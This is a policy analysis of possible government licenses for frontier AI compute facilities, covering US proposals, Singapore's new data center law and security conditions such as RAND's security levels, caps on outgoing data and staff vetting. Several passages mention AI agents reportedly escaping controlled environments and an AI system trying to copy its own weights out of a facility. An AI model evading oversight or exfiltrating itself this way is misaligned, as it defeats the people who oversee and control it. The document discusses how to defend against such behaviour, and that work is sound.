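# Conditions a Government License Could Impose on Frontier Compute Facilities

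## What a compute facility license is and who has proposed one

A frontier compute facility is a data center, or a linked group of data centers, with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI systems. A compute facility license is a government's permission to run such a facility, and running one without a license is unlawful. A public body (the licensing authority) grants the license on stated criteria, attaches duties that last as long as the license does, and can revoke it. The company that runs the facility (the operator) holds the license, whether or not it owns the chips or trains the models. Singapore's data center licensing law dates from October 2026. In the United States, the idea goes back at least to May 2023, when Microsoft recommended such licenses, which it would have needed itself.

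Data center companies usually give the size of a site as its critical IT load, the maximum electrical power in megawatts that the site can supply to its computing and network equipment. Dividing this load by the power used per chip gives a rough estimate of how many chips the site can run, though power use varies between chip generations. A current AI chip and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so a critical IT load of 10 MW (10,000 kW) can power about 7,000 chips.

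For comparison, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) reports that the supercomputer the company built in Iowa for OpenAI's GPT models had more than 10,000 AI chips and ranked among the world's top five when it opened in 2020. Sites under construction in 2026 are far bigger. One is Mark Zuckerberg's data center in Louisiana, which is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity a year as New Orleans, according to the findings in Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). At the same conversion rate, a 1,000 MW site would hold about 700,000 chips.

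### How a license differs from its neighbors

Registration is the mildest of the measures that people confuse with a license. The operator tells the government that a site exists, and perhaps what is in it, but doesn't need anyone's permission. The United States had such a rule for a time. An executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report to the government, according to a letter four senators wrote while the order was in force (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, 2024).

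Certification is a finding that a thing meets a standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way, and *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the agency's process to AI models. A certificate can partly serve as a license if the law forbids selling the product without one, but it applies to a design, while a facility license covers an operator and how it runs a site day to day. A construction permit allows someone to put up a building but does little to control what happens inside afterwards. This matters for compute facilities because an operator can replace the chips in a finished data center several times.

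A full license has six parts. The first is a legal prohibition on running a facility above a certain size without permission. To get permission, the operator submits an application and must show that the site qualifies. The authority judges the application against criteria, such as the strength of the site's security. Once the site is running, the operator must keep meeting the license conditions, such as a duty to report certain customers. The authority supervises compliance through reports and visits. Sanctions, from fines up to withdrawal of the license, give the operator an incentive to comply.

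The parts depend on one another. Withdrawing a license does not force a facility to stop operating unless the law prohibits unlicensed operation, and without supervision the government must trust the operator to meet the conditions. Most of the American proposals below have two or three of the six parts.

### Why regulators look at the building

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast chips, which are physical objects, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are hard to control because anyone with access can copy the files. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Whoever controls the chips can deny a user access to them. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the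 chips.

Cost also limits the number of sites. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, and at $1 billion for a single model by 2027 if the trend held. Few firms can pay that, so a licensing authority would have few operators to watch. Applying the same rule to every company that uses AI would be unworkable.

Proponents of this approach acknowledge its limits. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and that some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little of it. An unsigned paper that appears to date from 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, adds that a developer could train a model in segments, each below the threshold, and that one person with little hardware can adapt a finished model to a new purpose. A facility license therefore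 works best before a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the facility, and can do very little afterwards.

### Microsoft's blueprint of May 2023

Microsoft published its proposal on May 25, 2023, a week after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to license the most capable models. The proposal divided the industry into applications, models and infrastructure, and left most applications to existing law. A new agency would license the development and deployment of "highly capable" models and require risk assessments, advance notice of large training runs, and testing by outside experts before release. Microsoft argued that the agency could not enforce this license effectively without also licensing data centers, so the first prominent American proposal for a facility license was mainly meant to help enforce the model license.

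To qualify, an operator would have to show technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and potentially in compliance with export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad. Microsoft compared this with the treatment of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure. It was slightly inconsistent about which data centers would be covered, describing them in one place as those that test or deploy highly capable models and in another as those that train and deploy them.

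Microsoft based some of a licensed operator's duties on banking rules. Banks must verify who their customers are, build a risk profile of each and watch transactions for suspicious activity, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. Microsoft wanted similar checks for computing, at least for sensitive uses, but left open whether the data center, the model developer or the seller of the application should collect the data. It also suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators report any use of computing power large enough to look like a major training run, which the regulator would then investigate.

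Those reports link the data center license to the model license. The regulator could check large runs at licensed sites against its list of licensed models and ask about any that were missing. Developers would have a matching duty to "know the cloud" and could use only licensed data centers. A developer trying to avoid the model license would therefore need an operator willing to risk losing its own license.

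Microsoft also proposed that data center operators help keep humans in control of AI systems that run electricity grids, water systems or city traffic. Developers would have to build a "safety brake" into these systems to disengage them if they misbehave. The systems could run only in licensed data centers, where the operator would have a separate way to intervene if the developer's brake failed.

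Microsoft asked whether a capable AI system could work around both, and answered that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models at the time, and found them unable to evade human oversight. That answer was fair in 2023 but is poor now. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September 2026 ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, urged faster action on AI bills and cited incidents in which autonomous AI agents had escaped controlled environments. If anything, these incidents strengthen the case for a control outside the AI system's own software, but they also make it harder to assume that the operator's control would hold.

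Microsoft described all this as early ideas, and two of the six parts have large gaps. It did not say how large a data center would have to be to need a license, so the scope of the prohibition is undefined. It also proposed no sanctions for the operator.

### Does licensing protect the incumbents?

One objection is that Microsoft was asking for a rule that established companies like itself could most easily satisfy. GeekWire made this point on the day of the announcement, noting that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance and that few competitors could match that.

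Microsoft's blueprint partly addresses the concern that licenses would be reserved for a closed list of giant cloud companies. A grid operator, for example, could build its own facility and qualify. Developers could choose among several licensed vendors or build their own facilities if they met the standards. These provisions do not address the cost of compliance, which weighs more on a small applicant than on Microsoft.

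A better reply to the objection, which Microsoft did not make, is that a facility license applies to whoever runs the machines. A start-up that rents computing power from a licensed operator needs no facility license, whereas under a model license it would have to go through the whole procedure itself. The companies that do need a facility license have already found the money for thousands of chips, and a compliance department costs little by comparison. Part of the objection remains, because several large cloud companies also build AI models, and customer checks would let them ask searching questions of competitors that rent from them.

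The strength of the complaint about incumbents depends largely on the licensing threshold. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing computing power, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing. A threshold of 1,000 chips would now cover sites as small as about 1.4 MW, where the complaint would be serious.

### What later proposals licensed

Later proposals in Congress tended to split up Microsoft's package, keeping reporting duties for data centers and customer checks for cloud companies, but giving the government the power to refuse permission for models rather than facilities.

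The unsigned paper of about 2023 comes closest to proposing a true facility license. Its proposal would require a license to gather more than about 1,000 AI chips, and the holder would have to show sufficient cybersecurity and to monitor and report large training runs. Separate licenses would cover training a powerful model and releasing it. The paper also describes a way to impose requirements without Congress. The government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts and grants, which would bind cloud companies that sell to it and, through them, their customers. Even this route would probably take two years.

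Senate proposals focused on the models. *Certified Safe* lists the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley issued in September 2023 as an endorsement of approval rules for frontier AI. In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office. The bill that grew out of it that December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would only require large data centers to report, but cloud companies and chip sellers would have to verify foreign customers, including who ultimately owns them. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a new office in the Commerce Department could review the model within 90 days and prohibit its deployment.

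Sanders's moratorium bill of March 2026 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require government approval of AI products before release. The bill would not license data centers, but would use the halt as leverage to get a rule about AI models.

These proposals also set widely different size thresholds for sites. The table converts the thresholds assuming 1.4 kW per chip and, for the 2024 Senate bill, 10^15 operations per second per chip, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision.

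| Proposal | Threshold as drafted | Approximate chips | Approximate power | Effect on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* | 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | License |
| Senate bill of 2024 | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | 140 MW | Report |
| Sanders's moratorium bill | Over 20 MW, with dense racks or liquid cooling | Up to 14,000 | 20 MW | No building or upgrading |

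The moratorium bill would also cover a site of any size that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined.

Outside Congress, most proposals would license the model or its developer. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need authorization before a large training run and a certificate before deployment. ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants a regulator with a three-tier licensing system for frontier developers. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the lawsuits that approval rules for releasing models could provoke, including free speech claims under the First Amendment. A rule about who may run a large data center seems less vulnerable to a free speech claim than a rule about who may publish a model, though this is a guess about how courts would rule.

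As of December 2026, no US federal license to operate a compute facility appears to exist. The government does license the export of advanced chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Running such chips in the United States requires no comparable permission. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. The bill on data centers above 20 MW that the Senate passed in November concerns who pays for the electricity grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

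*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes pending safety bills that deal mostly with developers and their models. Their provisions include emergency orders against a dangerous model and a duty to be able to shut AI systems down. One of the bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Data centers draw political attention chiefly for their power use, water use and location, and in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on both data centers and model safety, but with a Republican in the White House, it calls their scope and timing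 uncertain.

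## Singapore's data center licenses and similar laws elsewhere

Singapore's law has all six parts of a full license, from the prohibition to the sanctions, but its aims are to prevent outages and save electricity. Parliament passed it on October 7, 2026, with the support of all MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Press reports of the debate mention no amendments, so the best guide to the law is the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced on September 8. The law is not yet in force, and the minister chooses the starting date. The Business Times' *Upgrade or retire?* reported in November that it should take effect in 2027. Existing operators will then have six months to apply for a license and may keep operating until they get a decision.

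The Ministry of Digital Development and Information justified the law partly by citing past failures. Its *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) describes an October 2023 cooling failure at one data center that disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused about 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who led the debate, argued that such disruptions can affect the whole economy, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

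### Two licenses with different purposes

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also regulates telecommunications, will administer two licenses. The first, the "major FDI licence" (for foundational digital infrastructure), deals with security and outages. It covers data center services at sites with a critical IT load of at least 10 MW. It also covers cloud companies that rent out computing resources or software platforms and earn at least S$100 million (US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years. The second, the "DC licence", deals with sustainability and covers almost any data center of at least 3 MW, enough for about 2,100 current AI chips.

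| | Security license | Sustainability license |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10 MW, or S$100 million a year in cloud revenue | 3 MW |
| Sites used only by their operator | Not covered | Covered |
| Main duties | Security measures, recovery plans, incident reports | Energy efficiency, regular compliance reports |
| Reports on changes of ownership | Not required | Required |

A company that sells data center services from a 10 MW site needs both licenses. The Straits Times reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers cross the thresholds for the security license.

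IMDA can refuse either license if it thinks granting the license would be against the public interest or might threaten national security. These grounds are broad enough for IMDA to reject an operator whose AI work worried the government. Applicants must also have an office in Singapore, at least one suitable local director or manager, and the finances required by the regulations. For the sustainability license, IMDA must consider energy and water efficiency and may consider what the applicant would bring to the economy. IMDA can make applicants compete for limited capacity and then turn their promises of jobs or clean power into license conditions. Each sustainability license states the critical IT load at which the site may run, which effectively caps the site's computing power.

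Some data centers are exempt from the sustainability license regardless of size, including those that the government runs on its own premises and those that universities run purely for research. A national AI cluster could therefore operate without the license that a private cluster of the same size would need.

### What the authority and the minister can do

IMDA may attach any conditions it chooses to the security license, for all holders or just one. It can change them but must first give the operator at least 28 days to object. The law itself requires holders to secure their services, limit interruptions, prepare for recovery and report incidents. The details will come in regulations and codes of practice, which IMDA was still working out when the law passed. A code has no legislative force, but holders must follow it, and IMDA can enforce it through a written direction. IMDA can also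 use a direction to order an audit or require the operator to fix a failing.

The minister's emergency power is much stronger. It applies when a threat to the continuous provision of a major data center or cloud service creates a serious, imminent danger to, for example, national security, the economy or public safety. The minister can then order any person or organization to take the necessary measures, including supplying real-time information from its computers. The order overrides contracts, and anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison.

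This power exists to keep services running, which limits its use against a dangerous AI system. If an AI agent were attacking a cloud provider, the minister could probably order the provider to isolate the affected machines. The power does not clearly extend to a training run that endangers people elsewhere while the data center keeps working normally.

IMDA can also suspend a security license for up to a year or revoke it, either for a breach of conditions or because continued operation is "undesirable in the public interest". Neither order can take effect until at least 14 days after IMDA serves it, so IMDA can't use them to halt a facility in an emergency. The maximum financial penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of the operator's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, but the maximum for ignoring a direction is S$100,000.

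The sustainability license gives IMDA similar powers but lets it issue directions only on energy and water efficiency or the administration of the license. In less serious cases, IMDA can reduce the site's permitted critical IT load. After an event serious enough to harm the "integrity" of the data center's operation, it can change a condition without waiting the 28 days. The law does not define integrity, so it is unclear whether an AI incident would qualify.

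The penalty for operating without a license is oddly small. An unlicensed operator faces a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offense continues after conviction. For a 50 MW site full of AI chips, the maximum daily fine comes to about 28 Singapore cents per chip. The law also does not expressly allow IMDA to close an unlicensed site.

Holders of the sustainability license must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired or given up a stake of 5% or more, has gained indirect control, or has bought the data center business. The law counts the holdings of relatives and business associates together. Some companies wanted a higher threshold because passive investors rarely influence daily operations. MDDI rejected this in its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), noting that 5% is a common benchmark in finance, telecommunications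 and energy. Holders only have to report these changes, so a buyer can acquire the company that holds the license without IMDA's approval. Taking over the license itself does require approval.

IMDA's officers can enter a licensee's premises to check compliance if the occupier consents or a magistrate issues a warrant. Once inside, they may examine equipment, copy records, operate computers and question staff. If they suspect that someone is hiding or destroying evidence of an offense, they can seek a warrant that also lets them use reasonable force and demand passwords.

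An operator that disagrees with a decision has 14 days to ask IMDA to reconsider and then 30 days to appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. The minister can consult an expert panel but need not follow its advice. The original decision normally stays in force during reconsideration and appeal. This process suits a regulator that needs quick compliance, but it gives the operator little protection against a bad decision because the law provides no appeal to an independent tribunal.

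### A developer's own 50 MW cluster

Suppose an AI developer builds a 50 MW data center in Singapore, fills it with about 36,000 chips and uses it only to train its own models. The developer needs a sustainability license because the site is far above the 3 MW threshold and the license expressly covers data centers run for the operator's "own use".

A data center that a developer uses only to train its own models almost certainly does not need the security license. The Schedule to the Digital Infrastructure Bill applies the 10 MW threshold to a "data centre facility service", which the bill defines to exclude a service "used solely by the party operating the data centre". The explanatory statement confirms that the definition leaves out enterprise data centers, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information says the same of sites used only for the operator's internal purposes. The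 license also covers only services whose loss would probably disrupt a large number of businesses, and an interrupted training run would mainly hurt the developer.

A developer may lose the exclusion if it also uses the site to run a chatbot for the public. The exclusion does not cover data centers used to provide cloud computing to unrelated parties, and the Schedule treats finished software delivered online as a type of cloud computing. The S$100 million revenue test leaves out such software, but the 10 MW test does not. A large site serving a chatbot on which many businesses depend could therefore need the security license, even though a site of the same size that only trains models would not.

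Corporate structure also matters. If the developer's subsidiary runs the building and the parent company owns the chips, the subsidiary is hosting another party's computers, which the definition includes. Yet MDDI describes the license as covering sites that serve parties "unrelated to the operator". IMDA will have to resolve this conflict between the text and the ministry's description.

The gap would also remain if a developer rented space. A landlord that controls how the building operates would need both licenses, but MDDI intends the security requirements to apply only to areas under the operator's direct control and says they will not cover customers' own equipment. The landlord would have to protect the building and its power supply, but the requirements would not cover the developer's servers, which hold the model weights.

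The minister can add services to the Schedule, but that probably wouldn't cover a cluster with no outside users, because the body of the law excludes it. Adding security conditions to the developer's sustainability license would be faster. On paper, IMDA may impose any conditions, but it is unclear whether a court would accept strict cybersecurity conditions on a license meant mainly for energy efficiency.

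### What the law does not require

The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the bill. The bill does not require operators to verify customers, report large training runs, record what their chips compute, or be able to shut down a particular AI workload.

Model weights get some indirect protection at sites with a security license. The bill's definition of an impaired service includes a loss of confidentiality for data stored at the site, so measures to protect a cloud provider's customers should also make their models harder to steal. How much harder depends on the regulations, for which MDDI plans to draw on international standards and accept existing industry certificates where possible. This suggests the regulations will require ordinary good practice rather than defenses against the most capable states.

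### Would operators move abroad?

The MP Sharael Taha warned against limiting growth so much that the next generation of AI infrastructure "simply goes elsewhere", according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. He asked what compliance would cost per megawatt and how that compared with costs in Singapore's regional competitors.

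Tan replied that cost mattered, but that Singapore had never competed on cheap land or electricity. He said it attracts work that needs reliability, security, good connections and closeness to business customers, and does not need to host every megawatt of data center capacity. He added that a recent contest for capacity had drawn more than 20 applications. Another MP, Edward Chia, argued that companies making long-term investments would value predictable rules.

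Tan's answer is convincing for cloud companies that serve banks in Singapore but weaker for AI training, which gains little from being near customers and can move to wherever power is cheap. The applications are also limited evidence of how operators will respond to the new rules. They appear to come from the exercise in which Singapore awarded 200 MW to four operators in August, before the bill reached Parliament, and they show only that operators want scarce capacity.

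So far the clearest costs are for operators of older data centers. IMDA will set limits on power usage effectiveness, the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Proposals that won capacity in August had to meet a limit of 1.25. Analysts told The Business Times that some older sites may be too expensive to upgrade. Singtel, a telecommunications company, plans to retire one of its data centers, though it says the decision predates the law. The efficiency rules should be easier to meet at a new AI site.

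The shortage of power probably discourages frontier developers more than either license does. Singapore's data centers have a total capacity of a little over 1,600 MW, so a single 1,000 MW site would equal more than half of that. A country with plenty of land and electricity would have more AI investment to lose if it imposed stricter conditions than its neighbors.

### China, Malaysia and the United Kingdom

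China has licensed data center businesses for years. Its Telecommunications Regulations require a permit to operate a telecommunications business, and the government's 2015 catalog of such businesses includes internet data centers and some cloud services. Because the permit covers services provided to others, a company that trained models in its own data center would seem not to need one, much as it falls outside Singapore's security license.

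Malaysia's rules are lighter. Since January 2022, its communications regulator has required cloud providers to hold a class license under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Providers get the license by registering and accepting standard conditions, so it is closer to a registration than to a license granted on an operator's merits.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add data centers to the existing rules for essential services without creating a license. Under those rules, operators must manage security risks and report serious incidents. The threshold would be 1 MW for sites that serve other companies and 10 MW for sites that a company runs for itself. The developer would therefore need no permission to open its 50 MW training cluster in the UK, but it would have security duties there that it would not have in Singapore.

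## Physical, cyber and personnel security conditions

Singapore's security license is meant to keep services running. A security condition for a frontier compute facility would go further and require the operator to stop outsiders from copying model weights, taking control of the cluster, or stealing or tampering with the chips.

Model weights get the most attention because stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that a thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted model, because many safeguards are part of the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research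 agenda.

A model's weights are easier to protect than the ideas behind it, because the weight files are huge and few people need to read them directly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of those ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system can probably stop. The fullest public account of SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose participants include AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for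 Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The table takes SL1 to SL4 from RAND and the SL5 measures from the draft.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
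| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access to weights, approval by several people, regular test attacks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connection, shielded rooms and racks, two vetted people present at all times |

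Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the gaps between levels grow much larger toward the top. An attacker that SL4 is meant to withstand can run more than 100 operations a year, so any one target gets limited attention. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on one target, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

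RAND did not design the levels for a regulator to copy into a license, and it describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts broadly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. The levels cover only theft, so an operator could meet SL4 and still be vulnerable to an attack that shuts the site down.

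The measures needed for each level will change too. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make poorly funded attackers more dangerous. If that happens, an operator that meets SL3 today could fall below it without changing anything, so the authority would have to update its requirements regularly.

It is hard to know which levels operators reach now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated in September 2024 that no company met SL3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers SL3 covers, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

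Those commitments are promises and do not show how a company would perform in a test. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the task force's lead said that companies' security levels were not public and that some model weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A company that allows this does not meet even SL2.

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, though RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Unlike outside researchers, a licensing authority could require an operator to provide confidential evidence of its security.

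### A list of measures or a defined attacker

The authority could write the condition as a list of measures, such as guards, encryption and background checks. Inspectors can easily check a site against a list, and operators know what they must buy. However, a site can have everything on the list and still be insecure, for instance because its equipment is misconfigured.

The alternative is to describe an attacker and require the operator to defeat it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for nuclear power plants with its "design basis threat". The public version describes a well-trained, armed team that is willing to die and may have vehicle bombs, help from an insider and the ability to launch a cyberattack. Details such as the team's size are secret. At least once every three years, the NRC stages a mock attack at each plant. Attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to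 reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. If the guards lose, the operator has to fix the weakness, even if it had followed its security plan exactly.

For a compute facility, the equivalent would mostly be a cyber exercise in which a government team tries to copy a dummy file the size of the model or take over the cooling system. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed such a team, which would get help from the military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI.

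The nuclear comparison weakens at SL4 and SL5, which would require a private company to withstand attacks by a foreign government. NRC rules do not require this of nuclear plants, because defending against enemy states is the government's job. A mock attack also can't reproduce years of work by 1,000 people. Testers can save time by starting with an employee's password or a compromised machine, but if they still fail, this shows only that the site resisted one team for a few weeks.

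Another RAND study, on how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, lists requirements, verification and enforcement as essential to a working system. A license could therefore require a short list of measures that inspectors can check, along with test attacks to show whether the measures work together.

### Buildings and hardware

Thiergart and colleagues divide an SL5 site into Red Zones, where staff may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and double sets of interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an employee. It also needs shielding against radio signals, because a skilled attacker can reconstruct data from the faint electromagnetic emissions that computers leak. The racks that process the most sensitive weights need their own shielding,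 which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of 10 billion.

Physical security features are hard to add later. If an authority first looked at security when an operator applied to switch on a finished site, it would be too late to move walls or shield rooms cheaply. The authority would need to approve the design before construction, or at least tell operators years ahead which security level they will have to reach.

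An attacker can also tamper with a chip at the factory, during shipping or during a repair. Under the draft standard, operators would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for example to check that they reject unauthorized software. Sampling works for design faults, which affect every chip, but is poor at finding a few altered ones. If an attacker altered 10 of the 36,000 chips at a 50 MW site and the operator tested a random 1% of all the chips, it would have only about a 10% chance of testing at least one altered chip. Sealed shipments and records of who handled each chip are therefore at least as important as testing.

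Some protections are beyond the operator's control. Manufacturers have to design security features into a chip years before selling it, and few customers are big enough to influence those designs. A license condition with a distant deadline could give every large buyer the same reason to ask for those features.

### Limits on outgoing data

The SL5 draft prohibits any connection between the protected network and outside networks. Inside the protected network, systems with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and approved software. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. This limit works even if an attacker has beaten every other defense undetected.

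The time to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it through a link capped at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker first compresses the model to a quarter of its size.

| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
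|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

These times assume that the attacker uses the link's full capacity. An attacker who tries to hide in normal traffic by using only a tenth of it needs ten times as long, which gives the operator more time to notice.

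Compression weakens the cap by shortening the time needed to copy a model. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, which an attacker can round to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. The copying time falls further if developers learn to build smaller models that are equally capable. An attacker may not need the weights at all, since a large collection of the model's answers can help train an imitation. The authority should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing and recalculate it for each new model.

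A cap on outbound data also restricts legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take six months, the cap must be about 0.5 megabits per second. That allows roughly 10,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a research team. But if each chatbot user receives about 40 words per second, the cap would support only about 250 users at once, so a site that serves a popular chatbot can't use a cap this tight.

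The draft might also make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. Such training normally requires sites to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, but the draft confines each enclave to one facility and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest, speculatively, that some sites could exchange updates once a day by courier.

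### Protecting data inside the chips

Encryption usually protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, where even the machine's administrator can't read it. Before sending a model's weights, the owner can request cryptographic proof from the chip that it is genuine and running approved software. If a license required this, a landlord or cloud company could run a customer's model without being able to copy it.

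Current confidential computing products do not meet SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. *AI Security Priorities* proposes dedicated hardware to guard weights where confidential computing is insufficient. A license condition could require confidential computing now, but relaxing the rules on guards and staff in exchange would be unwise.

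### Power and cooling controls

Computers also control a data center's chillers, pumps and circuit breakers, and outside contractors often maintain these systems over the internet. An attacker who gained control of them could overheat or switch off thousands of chips without accessing the model. The 2023 cooling failure at a Singapore data center suggests what a deliberate attack could do.

RAND's SL3 extends supply chain checks to air conditioners, mainly because a compromised device can help a thief reach the model weights. A license would therefore need additional conditions to prevent sabotage, such as requiring the operator to keep building controls on a separate network, let contractors connect only for approved jobs, and make sure staff can run the cooling by hand. These precautions are standard in other industries and should cost far less than shielding a building.

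### Staff

A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so an employee with the right access could bypass the cap on outgoing data in minutes. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels by access to models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances, and people in the two highest levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people. The company also watches for warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

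Two-person rules are expensive at a large site because chips and cables fail constantly and every repair would need two cleared people. They also do not help if both people are working for the attacker. Monitoring employees raises privacy problems, and labor laws on these vary by country.

The greatest weakness of private vetting is that a company can't search government intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting inherently limited and say that companies may need the government's help, perhaps through new legal powers. A licensing law could provide those powers. US law already requires FBI fingerprint checks on people with unescorted access to nuclear plants, and a similar rule could cover compute facilities. Checks on owners and directors would be a separate condition.

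This vetting does not apply to an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the facility. Thiergart and colleagues treat such an attempt as a form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. The cap on outgoing data would work against an AI system as well as a human thief.

### What the US government has tried

The most detailed official terms so far are in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule restricted exports of AI chips to most of the world but let approved data center companies import them more easily if they accepted conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

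Approved companies would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. They would also have had to use server rooms without windows, protect each site with either roving guards or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response, and report theft or tampering during shipping within 30 days. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries would have needed an escort to enter a site. A company that broke the terms could have lost its approved status.

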